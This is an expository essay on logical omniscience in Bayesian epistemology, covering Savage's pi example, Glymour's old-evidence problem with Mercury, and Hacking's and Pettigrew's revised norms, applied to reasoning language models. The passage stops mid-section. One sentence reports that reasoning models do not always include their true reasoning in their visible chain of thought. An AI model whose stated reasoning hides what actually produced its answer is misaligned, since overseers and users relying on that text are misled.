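# Computation as evidence and the conclusions of reasoning AI systems

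## Why deduction seems unable to change a rational belief

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how degrees of belief should fit together and how they should change. It expresses a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The theory goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and it gives a good account of how people should learn from observation. Read literally, though, it requires a rational person to be certain already of everything that follows from what she knows, so no calculation could ever give her a reason to change her mind. Yet mathematicians and chess players change their minds by calculating every day, and the leading AI models often answer questions better when they first write out long stretches of reasoning.

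### Credences, and how evidence moves them

Three axioms govern credences at any one time. No credence is below 0. A logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their individual credences. Credences that obey these axioms are called coherent.

Change over time needs a further rule, and for that a further quantity, the credence in a hypothesis h given a piece of evidence e:

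P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

Conditionalization is the rule that on learning e, the new credence in h is the old credence in h given e. In practice one strikes out every possibility that e excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' theorem rewrites the same quantity in a form that is easier to use:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives the example of a university where 35 per cent of students take a philosophy class at some point, 20 per cent of all students have high grades, and 25 per cent of those who take philosophy have high grades. Someone who picks a student at random and learns that she has high grades should raise their credence that she takes philosophy from 0.35 to 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 0.4375.

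The odds form of the calculation shows more clearly what the evidence contributes. The odds on h after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if h is true divided by its probability if h is false. The odds start at 35 to 65, or 7 to 13. High grades go to 25 per cent of philosophy students and, by subtraction, about 17.3 per cent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 13/9. Multiplying gives odds of 7 to 9, a probability of 0.4375, as before. An observation with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

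### Why coherence seems to demand omniscience

The best-known argument for the axioms is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes that a person with a credence of 0.75 in some claim will regard $75 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person would find acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. She buys a ticket on A for $75 and a ticket on not-A for $30. Exactly one of them pays out, so she spends $105 to collect $100. Credences that obey the axioms never expose anyone to a Dutch book.

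The same argument applies to logic. If she has a credence of 0.9 in a complicated sentence that she doesn't know is a logical truth, she will sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A logical truth is always true, so she is sure to lose ten cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows that, in general, a credence of q in a logical truth costs its holder 1 − q per dollar staked, so only q = 1 avoids a loss. If h entails e, then "if h, then e" is itself a logical truth, so anyone certain of h must also be certain of e. Coherence thus seems to require logical omniscience, or certainty about every logical truth and every consequence of what one knows.

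In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, raised the difficulty by asking what a person should do if she has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Most people would instead assign a credence of 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits and reason from there. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an everyday version, in which a speaker who does not know the twelfth digit of pi may still be more confident that it is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. This seems sensible, since six digits are greater than 3 and only three are smaller. But the twelfth digit after the decimal point is 9, and this speaker would sell for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 9. By the standard of the betting argument, she is as incoherent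 as the person with the two overpriced tickets.

The two cases differ, however. A bookmaker can exploit credences of 0.75 and 0.30 by knowing only the credences, but to exploit the even spread over digits he has to know the digit. A bookmaker who has seen how a coin landed can likewise take money from anyone who puts 0.5 on heads, and nobody calls that 0.5 irrational. Much therefore depends on what a "sure" loss is. If it means a loss that someone can foresee, a person can put an intermediate credence on an undecided mathematical claim without being exposed to one. If it means a loss in every logically possible state of the world, the demand for omniscience stands, although no mechanical procedure can tell in general which sentences are logical truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books, a person forced to quote odds on a sentence that she knows to be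 either logically true or logically false might do better to name 0 or 1 at random, since she may hit the right value, while any number in between exposes her to a certain loss. Her evidence may nonetheless support a number in between.

The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thought the demand for logical omniscience was plainly absurd. He wrote that it should be no more irrational to be ignorant of the least prime number above one million than to be ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Under the standard theory, only ignorance of the prime is irrational. Ian Hacking had already answered Savage in 1967 with weaker axioms that require certainty only about what a person has worked out.

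### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Savage's puzzle concerns credences in mathematics. Clark Glymour found that the same trouble reaches empirical science, and his example was the orbit of Mercury.

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward slightly with each revolution. The pull of the other planets explains most of this motion, more than 500 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Urbain Leverrier calculated the unexplained remainder in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series after its first terms without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error, until Eric Doolittle got nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a different method in 1912. By then the unexplained remainder was put at 45 seconds,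 give or take 5. On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new general theory of relativity accounted for 43 seconds. Janssen and Renn (2021) recount in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* that he said years later that the result had given him heart palpitations. Other physicists also found the argument extremely forceful.

Glymour (1980) argues in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that Bayesian theory cannot explain why the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was known before general relativity, is evidence for that theory.

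1. Astronomers in 1915 already know e, so P(e) = 1.
2. Then P(not e) = 0, and so P(h and not e) = 0 as well. All of the credence in h therefore lies where e is true: P(h and e) = P(h).
3. Hence P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e) = P(h) / 1 = P(h).

Because the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was already known, it has probability 1 whether general relativity is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and conditionalizing on the anomaly leaves general relativity exactly as credible as before. This seems to imply that an old fact can never support a new theory, even though Copernicus argued from observations made over millennia and Newton from laws that Kepler had already established.

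Allowing that nobody is ever quite certain of an observation barely changes the result. If P(e) is 0.99 and h entails e, a credence of 0.20 in h rises only to 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.202. A better reply is to use the credence one would have had in e if one had not known it. This works well enough for coins: after three tosses, one judges the fairness of the coin by how probable the outcome was before the tosses. Glymour objected that there is no such earlier point in the case of Mercury. Confidence in the anomaly grew over sixty years, and may have shrunk and grown again, so history does not supply a single earlier credence to use. Garber was willing to suppose that some version of the reply could work, but he saw that it would still leave half of the problem unsolved. It might explain why the anomaly counts as good evidence for relativity today, but it cannot explain why Einstein's actual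 confidence went up in November 1915.

The second difficulty concerns conditionalization itself. Einstein received no new data while he calculated. If conditionalization applies only when new evidence arrives, it doesn't apply to his calculation, but then it also doesn't forbid changing one's credences on a whim. Bayesians usually avoid this problem by treating "no new evidence" as learning a trivial logical truth, which excludes no possibility and so changes nothing. On that reading, Einstein violated conditionalization by becoming more confident.

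The history makes it hard to believe that Einstein did anything wrong. Two years earlier, he and his friend Michele Besso had calculated how much of the same anomaly an earlier theory of gravitation, the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, could explain, and found that it yielded only 18 of the missing seconds. Einstein kept the theory, which Janssen and Renn think was perfectly rational, since such a shortfall was disappointing but did not refute it. According to Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, he gave the theory up mainly because of another calculation, which he connected with the Mercury problem. In 1913 he had checked whether the field equations held for a rotating frame of reference and, after several mistakes, had obtained the answer he wanted. In autumn 1915 he redid the calculation and found that they did not hold. So within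 a few weeks one calculation lowered his confidence in the old theory and another raised his confidence in the new one, while the astronomers' figure for Mercury stayed the same.

Garber concluded that Einstein's credence rose because he discovered that the theory entails the anomaly, and not because of e itself. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the entailment as soon as she wrote the theory down and allowed for it in her first credence, so Glymour's result is correct for her. The puzzles about Mercury and pi therefore have the same root. Garber's remedy was to let the Bayesian agent be uncertain whether h entails e and then learn that it does. *The Problem of Old Evidence*, a blog post, blames the limits of the human intellect rather than Bayesian theory. There is some truth in this, but anyone with a limited intellect would still need another theory.

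### Machines that reason before they answer

Limited reasoners now include machines. A language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that writes by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers first got models to do this by including a few worked examples with the question, but now they train models to do it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training method. The model generates a solution step by step, a checking program or a second model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the first model to make successful solutions more probable.

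When the model has no search engine or other tool to call on, the only new text it takes in between question and answer is text it has just produced. The question and the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, stay the same. By the standard of conditionalization, nothing has occurred that could justify a different answer, yet the model often gives a different answer than it would have without reasoning. Users can easily compare the two because developers release models whose reasoning can be turned up or down. The Chinese model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, has one mode without reasoning and two modes of increasing effort.

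How much reasoning helps depends on the task. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tested models on writing formal specifications, which state exactly, in a logical language, what a piece of software must do. Thinking mode improved every model on every measure, with relative gains from 19 to 2,466 per cent, though a success rate can grow by the top figure only if it starts below 4 per cent. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) put factual questions to 30 pairs of models, one of each pair with thinking and one without, and found a much weaker effect. Accuracy rose in 18 pairs, by an average of 2.3 percentage points over all 30, and in one pair it fell by 11, largely because the thinking versions declined to answer more often. The benefit was greatest on medium-hard questions and had vanished by the seventh tier of difficulty. According to the study, reasoning helps a model retrieve what training stored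 in it but stores nothing new. This is what one would expect if a chain of thought works as calculation does for people, bringing out what is already implicit in the material but not supplying facts the material lacks.

### The reasoner and the onlooker

Two parties may change their credences when a calculation ends, and the theory treats them differently. One is the reasoner, who carries out the calculation and has to decide whether it should change their own credence. Einstein was in this position in November 1915, and so is a model writing its chain of thought, if a model can be said to have credences at all. Both puzzles are about the reasoner, who has nothing new to conditionalize on.

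The onlooker sees only the result of somebody else's calculation, and asks whether it should change her own credence. When David Hilbert, Einstein's competitor in Göttingen, wrote to congratulate him the next day, he had a report that a very able physicist had derived the right figure. Such a report is an observation that was not certain beforehand, so the odds form applies to it as it does to the student's grades. Suppose that a model labels 90 per cent of true claims "true", and 20 per cent of false ones. The label "true" then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and should move an onlooker from even odds to 9 to 2, a credence of about 0.82.

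The puzzle still partly applies to her. If the claim is a theorem, an omniscient onlooker would have started with a credence of 1 in it and could learn nothing about it from the model. To begin at even odds, she needs a theory of rational belief that allows for ignorance of mathematics. Unlike the reasoner, she also has to worry that the chain of thought she reads may not have produced the answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that reasoning models do not always include their true reasoning in the text.

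The same person can be both a reasoner and an onlooker. An onlooker becomes a reasoner by working through someone else's proof step by step, and a reasoner who later relies on her own old notes is an onlooker to them. In the 1913 manuscript, Einstein recorded Mercury's motion under the *Entwurf* theory as 1,821 seconds of arc per century and wrote "independently checked" next to it. It later came to light that the result was a hundred times too big, because he and Besso had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large in a formula that squares the mass.

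## Probability for people who have not worked everything out

According to the betting argument, anyone who assigns probability 0.9 to a logical truth is irrational, because she will accept bets that lose money in every logically possible state of the world. Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the states that matter are the ones she has not yet excluded, which may include some that are logically impossible. He kept the betting argument and the general shape of the axioms but gave up the assumption that a rational person can always tell which sentences are logical truths.

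### Hacking's revised axioms

Hacking started from the fact that a bet pays only when somebody finds out whether the claim is true, so a bet on a remote digit of pi stays unsettled until somebody computes the digit. He also attached credences to sentences, not to the circumstances in which the sentences are true. Before the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma were proved equivalent, given the other usual axioms of set theory, a person could therefore rationally have been more confident of one than of the other. If credences attached to circumstances, that would have been irrational even then.

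Hacking then needed a notion of possibility for people who have not finished thinking. On his account, a sentence is possible for a person until she knows it is false. He used "know" in an examiner's sense, which credits her only with what she has actually learned or worked out. She may know p, know that if p then q, and know that modus ponens (the rule for inferring q from those premises) is valid, and still not know q because she has never put them together. Hacking refused to add any rule that would automatically extend her knowledge, even by one easy step, because he thought such rules lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

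As Dogramaci (2018) reports in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, this changes two of the three standard axioms:

- If a person knows that a sentence is a logical truth, her credence in it should be 1.
- If she knows that two sentences cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true should be the sum of her credences in each.

The revised axioms still rule out credences below 0. Under the revised Dutch book theorem, if a person's credences obey these axioms, a bettor who knows no more than she does cannot be sure of winning against her.

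Savage's example of a digit of pi shows that this still constrains her credences. She knows that exactly one of the ten digits is right, so her ten credences must add up to 1. If she puts only 0.05 on each digit, she will accept $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if that digit is right. A bookmaker who knows no more about pi than she does can buy all ten tickets for $50 and collect $100. If she puts 0.1 on each digit, he can't guarantee a profit unless he knows more than she does.

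Hacking also held that the theory should treat facts alike whether people find them by reasoning or by observation. His example was the soap films of the nineteenth-century physicist Joseph Plateau. Finding the surface of least area that spans a given closed curve is a mathematical problem, and a very hard one for most curves. But a soap film settles into a surface whose area no small change can reduce, so anyone can bend a wire into the curve, dip it in soapy water and look. It would be strange to call a person irrational for not calculating the shape but merely uninformed for not dipping the wire. The example shows that people can learn a mathematical fact by observation, which the standard theory does not allow for. It does not prove that the two kinds of ignorance are always equivalent, since a film can settle into a surface that is not the smallest, and a proof cannot go wrong in that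 way.

### Which possibilities count

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has since built Hacking's suggestion into a general theory. He first notes that the betting argument has the same structure as James Joyce's newer argument for the axioms, which is about accuracy. We can measure a credence's error as the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. A credence of 0.9 in a logical truth then has an error of 0.01, while a credence of 1 has none. If the sentence is true in every state under consideration, the credence of 1 is more accurate in all of them, and holding 0.9 looks foolish. But if we add a single state in which the sentence is false, the credence of 1 has an error of 1 there and 0.9 has an error of 0.81, so neither credence is more accurate in every state.

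Both arguments rule out a choice because some alternative is better in every possible state. How strict the resulting standard is therefore depends on what "possible" means, and philosophers have proposed very different readings. Smithies (2015) points out in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* that even stopping at logical possibility is hard to justify, since it requires certainty about logic but not about arithmetic.

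| States that count as possible | What a rational person must be certain of |
|---|---|
| Only the actual one | Every truth |
| All the ways things could really have been | Every truth that could not have been otherwise, such as that water is H2O |
| Those that perfect reasoning without observation could not exclude | Logic, arithmetic and whatever else such reasoning can settle |
| Those that are logically consistent | Every logical truth |
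| Those that might be actual by the person's own lights | Whatever she already treats as settled |
| Those that she has not yet ruled out by observing or reasoning | Whatever holds in all the states that remain |

Nobody thinks a person irrational just because another choice would have turned out better. Pettigrew explains this by saying that rationality means doing one's best from a limited point of view, and he argues that the same point counts against every reading that relies on information the person lacks. If she has never ruled out a state, she cannot see that her choice is worse than another in all the remaining states. He therefore adopts the last reading in the table and calls the states she has not ruled out "personally possible". His example is a first-year logic student considering Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". She understands every word, and she is surely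 not irrational to doubt it when she starts drawing up its truth table, or to become more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

### How logical facts shrink the field

Pettigrew's norm, Personal Probabilism, requires that a person be able to give each of her personally possible worlds a weight, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1, so that her credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. A theorem of de Finetti's shows that a bookmaker can find bets that lose her money in every one of those worlds exactly when no such weights exist. Under the same condition, and only then, some other set of credences is more accurate than hers in every one of those worlds.

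Suppose someone has credences in just three sentences, A, B and C, and that C is the sentence "A or B", though she has not yet noticed this. There are eight ways to assign true or false to the three sentences, and as far as she knows, all eight are possible.

| World | A | B | C | Left once she sees that C is "A or B" | Left once she also sees that A and B cannot both be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
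| 1 | true | true | true | yes | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | no | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes | yes |
| 6 | false | true | false | no | no |
| 7 | false | false | true | no | no |
| 8 | false | false | false | yes | yes |

At the start she may have any credences between 0 and 1. She may even be more confident of A than of C, although A entails C. When she sees how C is built, she rules out four worlds, and her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. When she sees that A and B exclude each other, she also rules out world 1, and her credence in C must equal the sum exactly, as the ordinary addition axiom requires. Each rule of the standard theory thus starts to apply when she learns the logical fact behind it.

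### Two ways of learning a logical fact

Sometimes a person already has a credence in the claim she learns. The student may be 70 per cent confident of Peirce's law when her tutor tells her that it is a logical truth. On Pettigrew's account, she should then conditionalize on what she learns, as she would on an observation, and the usual arguments for conditionalization still apply.

In the table of eight worlds, by contrast, she had no credence in any sentence saying that C is "A or B"; she came to see that it is, and four worlds dropped out. Pettigrew argues that a theory of logical learning needs both forms. The case of Mercury shows why it needs credences in sentences about logical relations. Let H be general relativity and E the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If Einstein had credences only in H and E, discovering that H entails E could at most remove the world where H is true and E is false.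 But he was already certain of E, so he already gave that world no credence, and removing it would change nothing. He needed the separate credence that Garber gave him, in the claim that H entails E.

Someone needs the second form when she has a credence in "H entails E" but does not yet understand "entails". To learn its meaning, she has to exclude the world where "H entails E" and H are both true and E is false. None of her three sentences is false in that world alone, so she can't exclude just that world by learning that one of them is true. She could add a fourth sentence that describes the world, but then she would have to learn what that sentence means, which raises the same problem. At some point she has to exclude worlds directly, rather than by learning a sentence.

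Conditionalization does not apply in such a case, because it requires an earlier credence in what was learned. Pettigrew replaces it with superconditioning. The reasoner assigns weights to the worlds so that the weights reproduce the present credences. When learning rules out some worlds, the reasoner drops the weights of those worlds, scales up the others until they sum to 1, and calculates the new credences from them. A plan for updating must use the same initial weights for every possible outcome of the inquiry.

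Suppose someone knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She is about to learn from a truth table whether A and B are both true.

| World | Weight now | Weight if both are true | Weight if they are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A and B | 2/12 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: A only | 1/12 | 0 | 1/10 |
| 5: B only | 6/12 | 0 | 6/10 |
| 8: neither | 3/12 | 0 | 3/10 |

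If both turn out true, all three of her credences become 1. If not, the remaining worlds, 3, 5 and 8, had 10/12 of the weight between them, and dividing by 10/12 gives new credences of 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". The proof that this is the right rule has the same structure as the one for credences at a single time. A bookmaker can guarantee that she loses overall, whatever she finds out, by offering her some bets now and others after she learns, if and only if her present credences and her plan fit no set of weights.

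In this example her three credences fix the weights. World 1 must have 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6, and the rest follow by subtraction. With all eight worlds open, the rule constrains her much less. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in each of A, B and C and has no idea how they are related. Equal weights on all eight worlds reproduce those credences, and on learning that C is "A or B" she moves to 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. Weights of 1/4 on each of worlds 1, 4, 6 and 7 also reproduce them, but then the same discovery rules out every weighted world except world 1, and she becomes certain of all three sentences. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from that change, so long as she planned it. Superconditioning gives a person a way to update consistently with the weights she has, but where her credences don't fix the weights, it permits unreasonable changes of mind.

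### Does the norm forbid anything?

Dogramaci thinks that one theory of this family, proposed by Robert Williams, forbids nothing, because every apparent violation can be treated as evidence that the person sees one more possibility. Williams wanted to allow for people impressed by the paradoxes of logic. Someone who has studied the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), for example, may reasonably wonder whether "p or not p" always holds. Williams therefore counted as possible whatever might be the case from the person's own point of view. Dogramaci imagines a student who follows a correct proof, is certain of every premise, and still doubts the conclusion. She breaks no rule, because she can always say that for her the conclusion might be false. Similarly, if someone puts 0.5 on rain, 0.5 on snow and only 0.75 on one or the other, we can always suppose that she thinks it might both rain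 and snow.

Pettigrew defends his norm by replying that the charge confuses two claims: that there is no sentence everybody must be certain of, which is true, and that nobody has to be certain of anything, which does not follow. He has proved to classes many times that "if p then q" yields "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world in which this fails. Normally the reasoning that rules out those worlds also raises his credence to 1. If one day it ruled them out but left his credence at 0.5, he would violate the norm.

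The reply works only if what a person has ruled out is a separate fact from her credence. If her confidence is the only evidence of what she has ruled out, Dogramaci's charge stands. Williams, in comments that Dogramaci records, suggested that a person's possibilities might depend on the logic she accepts, whatever she happens to say at the moment. But then the original problem returns, because anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic must also be confident of Fermat's last theorem.

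Dogramaci prefers to repair Hacking's version, which rests on knowledge. He replaces "knows" with "is in a position to know", because otherwise a person could avoid every demand by refusing to believe what is obvious. He also limits the demand to questions that she has considered or ought to consider. She is in a position to know a simple consequence of what she knows, but not Fermat's theorem unless she has a proof. He also adds rules about reasoning, so that a person who considers a proof should become certain of the conclusion because of the proof, and not just arrive at the right probability by luck. These changes give the norm some content, but they rely on the phrase "in a position to know", which Dogramaci does not define.

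### Why the easy steps cannot simply be required

Skipper and Bjerring make a related complaint in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. They call Hacking's principles "extremely weak" because they don't require a person to respect any entailment, however trivial. They quote Ellery Eells, who noted that Hacking's bookmaker knows only as much as his customer. If she is unaware of an incoherence in her credences, so is he, and she counts as rational just because she hasn't noticed it. Ordinary people are better at logic than these principles require, and a theory of how they reason should reflect that.

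If people with a single set of credences must respect every obvious entailment, they must also respect the unobvious entailments that chains of obvious steps lead to. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives a short proof. A person respects an entailment if they have at least as much credence in the conclusion as in the premise. In a long proof where each line obviously follows from the one before, a person who respects every step has credence that never falls from one line to the next. Their credence in the last line is therefore at least as high as in the first, so they respect the entailment between the two, even if it is not obvious. Skipper and Bjerring show that the same problem arises within an impossible world. If its truths include everything that follows from them by one trivial step, they include everything that follows by any number of such steps.

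Skipper and Bjerring model the reasoning a person can do without assuming that she has already done it. They give her a set of inference rules and a number n, the number of steps she can take. With only the rule that leads from "A and B" to A, she can get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A in two steps but not in one. Each impossible world is a list of sentences, and reasoning adds to the list whatever she can reach from it in n steps, while the probability of the world stays the same. Suppose the worlds containing "A and B" have a total probability of 0.8, but many of them lack A, so her credence in A is only 0.3. After one step of reasoning she can raise it to at least 0.8. In the appendix to *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents*, they prove more generally that if B follows from A in n steps, some course of n steps leaves her credence in B at least as high as her credence in A. She can also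 become certain of any logical truth that she can prove from no premises in n steps.

Pettigrew regards the two projects as complementary, since Skipper and Bjerring describe how someone reaches a logical discovery and he says what she should do with her credences once she has made it. That division of labour seems fair, but it means his theory does not specify which worlds a competent person ought to have excluded by now. He answers the worry about lazy thinkers separately, by weighing the effort of thinking against its benefits.

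### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies defends logical omniscience, the requirement that Hacking wanted to drop. He thinks it is a true account of ideal rationality, which ordinary people approach to different degrees, rather than a convenient falsehood like the assumption in ecological models that animal populations vary continuously. He quotes Richard Foley's objection that knowing every empirical fact would also be an ideal, yet nobody thinks people are irrational for falling short of it.

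Smithies replies that logic and observation differ, and that forcing them into a single theory distorts both. He imagines a demon like Descartes's. If the demon feeds someone false sensations, she may be wrong about nearly everything around her and still be perfectly rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her, and makes "p and q" seem false when p and q both seem true, it has damaged her rationality. Smithies explains this difference by holding that logical truths themselves justify belief in them. Everybody then has justification to believe every logical truth, though experience and training determine how much of that justification they can use. He accepts that everyday standards of rationality allow for human limits.

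The demon's victim gets the simplest logic wrong, however, which tells us little about someone who doubts Fermat's theorem. David Christensen, on whom Smithies draws, tries to connect the two cases with an example about two hikers. Cherry and Kelly both know that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger. Kelly also knows that she is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, and only Kelly is being irrational. Christensen says that removing every failure like Kelly's eventually leads to logical omniscience. Dogramaci objects that Kelly is irrational because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Following Gilbert Harman, he holds that a rational person avoids cluttering her mind, so she has no duty to infer, for example, that either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. Smithies may have shown that people are permitted to believe every logical truth, but not that they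 are required to. Dogramaci also denies that a perfectly rational person must calculate at unlimited speed. He thinks that would make her an ideal calculator, and that calculating speed isn't part of rationality.

Pettigrew partly keeps Smithies's asymmetry. On his account, beings who could reason instantly and without effort would have to know all of logic, but they would still need effort to observe the world. This seems the better explanation, since it accounts for the appeal of the ideal without treating logical ignorance as a fault in people who need time to work out proofs. Whichever side is right about ideal beings, the puzzle about Einstein in 1915 concerns a rational person who had not yet done the calculation. Smithies's everyday standards have to cover that case, and something like Hacking's axioms is still necessary for it.

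### What a language model has ruled out

Pettigrew discusses an objection called revenge. A person may fail to notice that a sentence is true in every logically possible world, so she might also fail to notice that it is true in every world she has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that this second failure is impossible, because a sentence is true in all the remaining worlds only once the person's own thinking has ruled out every world where it is false, and she cannot do that without realising it.

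However, a single list of excluded worlds combines her discoveries automatically, whether or not she has done so. In the eight-world example, she might see on Monday that C is "A or B", which removes worlds 2, 4, 6 and 7. On Tuesday, while thinking about something else, she might work out that A and B cannot both be false, which removes world 8. C is true in the three remaining worlds, so the norm requires her to be certain of C. But she may never have put the two discoveries together, just as Hacking's thinker may know both premises of a modus ponens and not the conclusion.

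Elga and Rayo replace the single list with a table, in which each row gives a person's credences in one condition where they might have to choose. Suppose two people are trying to complete a crossword entry and know only that its last two letters are MT. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say at once that it ends in MT if asked, but only one of them thinks of it. The other has the information for spelling the word but not for solving the puzzle. Logical competence then belongs to the table as a whole. Each obvious step has to be available in the conditions that bring it to mind, but no single row has to contain every step. In another example, Moriarty offers Watson a £5 ticket that pays £100 if a tangled sentence about the weather is true. Watson at first gives the sentence a fair chance of being true. He then considers it part by part, adding what he learns about each part to every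 row of his table, and declines the ticket when he finds that the sentence requires it to be sunny and windy but not both, which is impossible.

The scheme fits language models fairly well. Suppose a model proves in one conversation that a large number is composite and assigns that claim a probability of 0.95. In a new conversation, without the proof, the same model with the same weights assigns it 0.05. Has the model ruled out that the number is prime?

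If "ruled out" means excluded by the text now in front of the model, the model has ruled the possibility out only in the first conversation. Each conversation can then be coherent on its own, and the model is just ignorant in the second. If it means excluded by anything the model could derive under some prompt, the second answer is irrational, but so is every failure to state a result that the model might have reached. For a capable model, that standard again requires something close to omniscience. Hacking's bookmaker can buy a $100 ticket on "composite" for $5 in the second conversation and sell one for $95 in the first, making $90 whatever the number is. He doesn't need to do any arithmetic, but he does need to have seen both conversations, and the model in each has seen only its own. He can therefore guarantee a profit against the model if we count it as one agent across all its conversations,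 but perhaps not if we count each conversation separately.

The separate count is more natural for a model with fixed weights and no memory beyond the conversation. Watson's discoveries apply to every row of his table because Elga and Rayo assume a perfect memory, and they say a fuller theory would probably have to relax the rule. For such a model, a derivation applies only to the rows whose context contains it.

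Even a table with many rows may be too simple. Schwarz describes a chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves although he knows every fact needed to explain it. Schwarz doubts that the player gave any credence to an impossible world where his move was safe, since it is hard to say what that world would be like. The player had the information but could not get at it in the form he needed. Dividing his beliefs into separate compartments does not fully explain the failure, because people who easily combine two or three facts often fail with seven or eight. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes divided beliefs from processing limits as explanations of failed deduction. One can try to tell these apart in a model by putting all the relevant facts into the conversation. If the model then answers correctly, its trouble was accessing the facts, and if it still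 goes wrong, its trouble was combining them.

A good sign that a model has ruled out a world is that the conversation contains a completed derivation that the model accepts when asked about it directly. No test should infer the model's exclusions from its final answer, because that would bring back Dogramaci's charge of emptiness. A model that accepts the derivation and then gives the result a probability of 0.6 appears to break Hacking's first axiom, but it may have a good reason. Ruling out a world is all or nothing, and real derivations sometimes contain mistakes, as did the first proof of Fermat's theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in public and Einstein's 1913 figure for Mercury. Pettigrew suggests that a process of thought rules out a world only if the process is reliable, but reliable processes also sometimes fail. If a model's derivations of a certain length go wrong one time in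 ten, it should not treat finishing one as ruling out every alternative. It has learned for certain only that its derivation reached this result, and it must weigh that fact as an onlooker would.

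## When more thinking is worth its cost

Hacking's theory seems to excuse laziness. If a person may doubt a theorem until she has worked it out, she can avoid blame by never working anything out. A student who never studies logic and assigns probability 0.5 to the claim in every textbook exercise breaks none of Hacking's axioms. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, notes that the demand for logical omniscience at least gave her an incentive to learn, since every theorem she learned brought her closer to the ideal.

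Hacking replied that the duty to reason comes from expected utility, not from coherence. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credence in each. A traveller can have coherent credences about when the train leaves and still be foolish not to check the timetable. Similarly, the student is at fault for not thinking if she could expect the benefit to outweigh the effort.

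### Why free information never hurts

This reply rests on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, the same year as Hacking's paper. Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose someone has to make a choice on Wednesday and can find something out on Tuesday for nothing. She will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Let V be the expected utility of the best act by her present credences, and V(E) the expected utility of the best act once she has learned E. If the possible results are E1 to Ek, Good's theorem states that

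P(E1) × V(E1) + … + P(Ek) × V(Ek) ≥ V

The proof takes three steps.

1. Call the act she would choose now a. Whatever she learns, she can still choose a, so V(E) is never lower than the expected utility of a given E.
2. The expected utility of a given each result, averaged over the results by her credence in them, equals its expected utility now, which is V.
3. The average of the V(E) terms is therefore at least V.

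The left side is strictly greater if she gives some credence to a result that would make another act better than a. So she may always take free information, and she ought to if it might change her decision.

The proof does not require the information to come from observation. Pettigrew applies it to the worlds a person has not yet ruled out, so working through a truth table can have value, just as checking a timetable can. Where her credences do not fix the weights of those worlds, he says she is required to think only if thinking is worthwhile on every set of weights that fits her credences. This rule is lenient towards very ignorant people, because the less their credences settle, the more sets of weights fit, and thinking may well look pointless on one of them.

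### Putting a price on each step

Getting logical information usually takes time and effort, which Pettigrew represents with a term, r. A person ought to reason when r is lower than the expected gain, which is the left side of Good's inequality minus the right.

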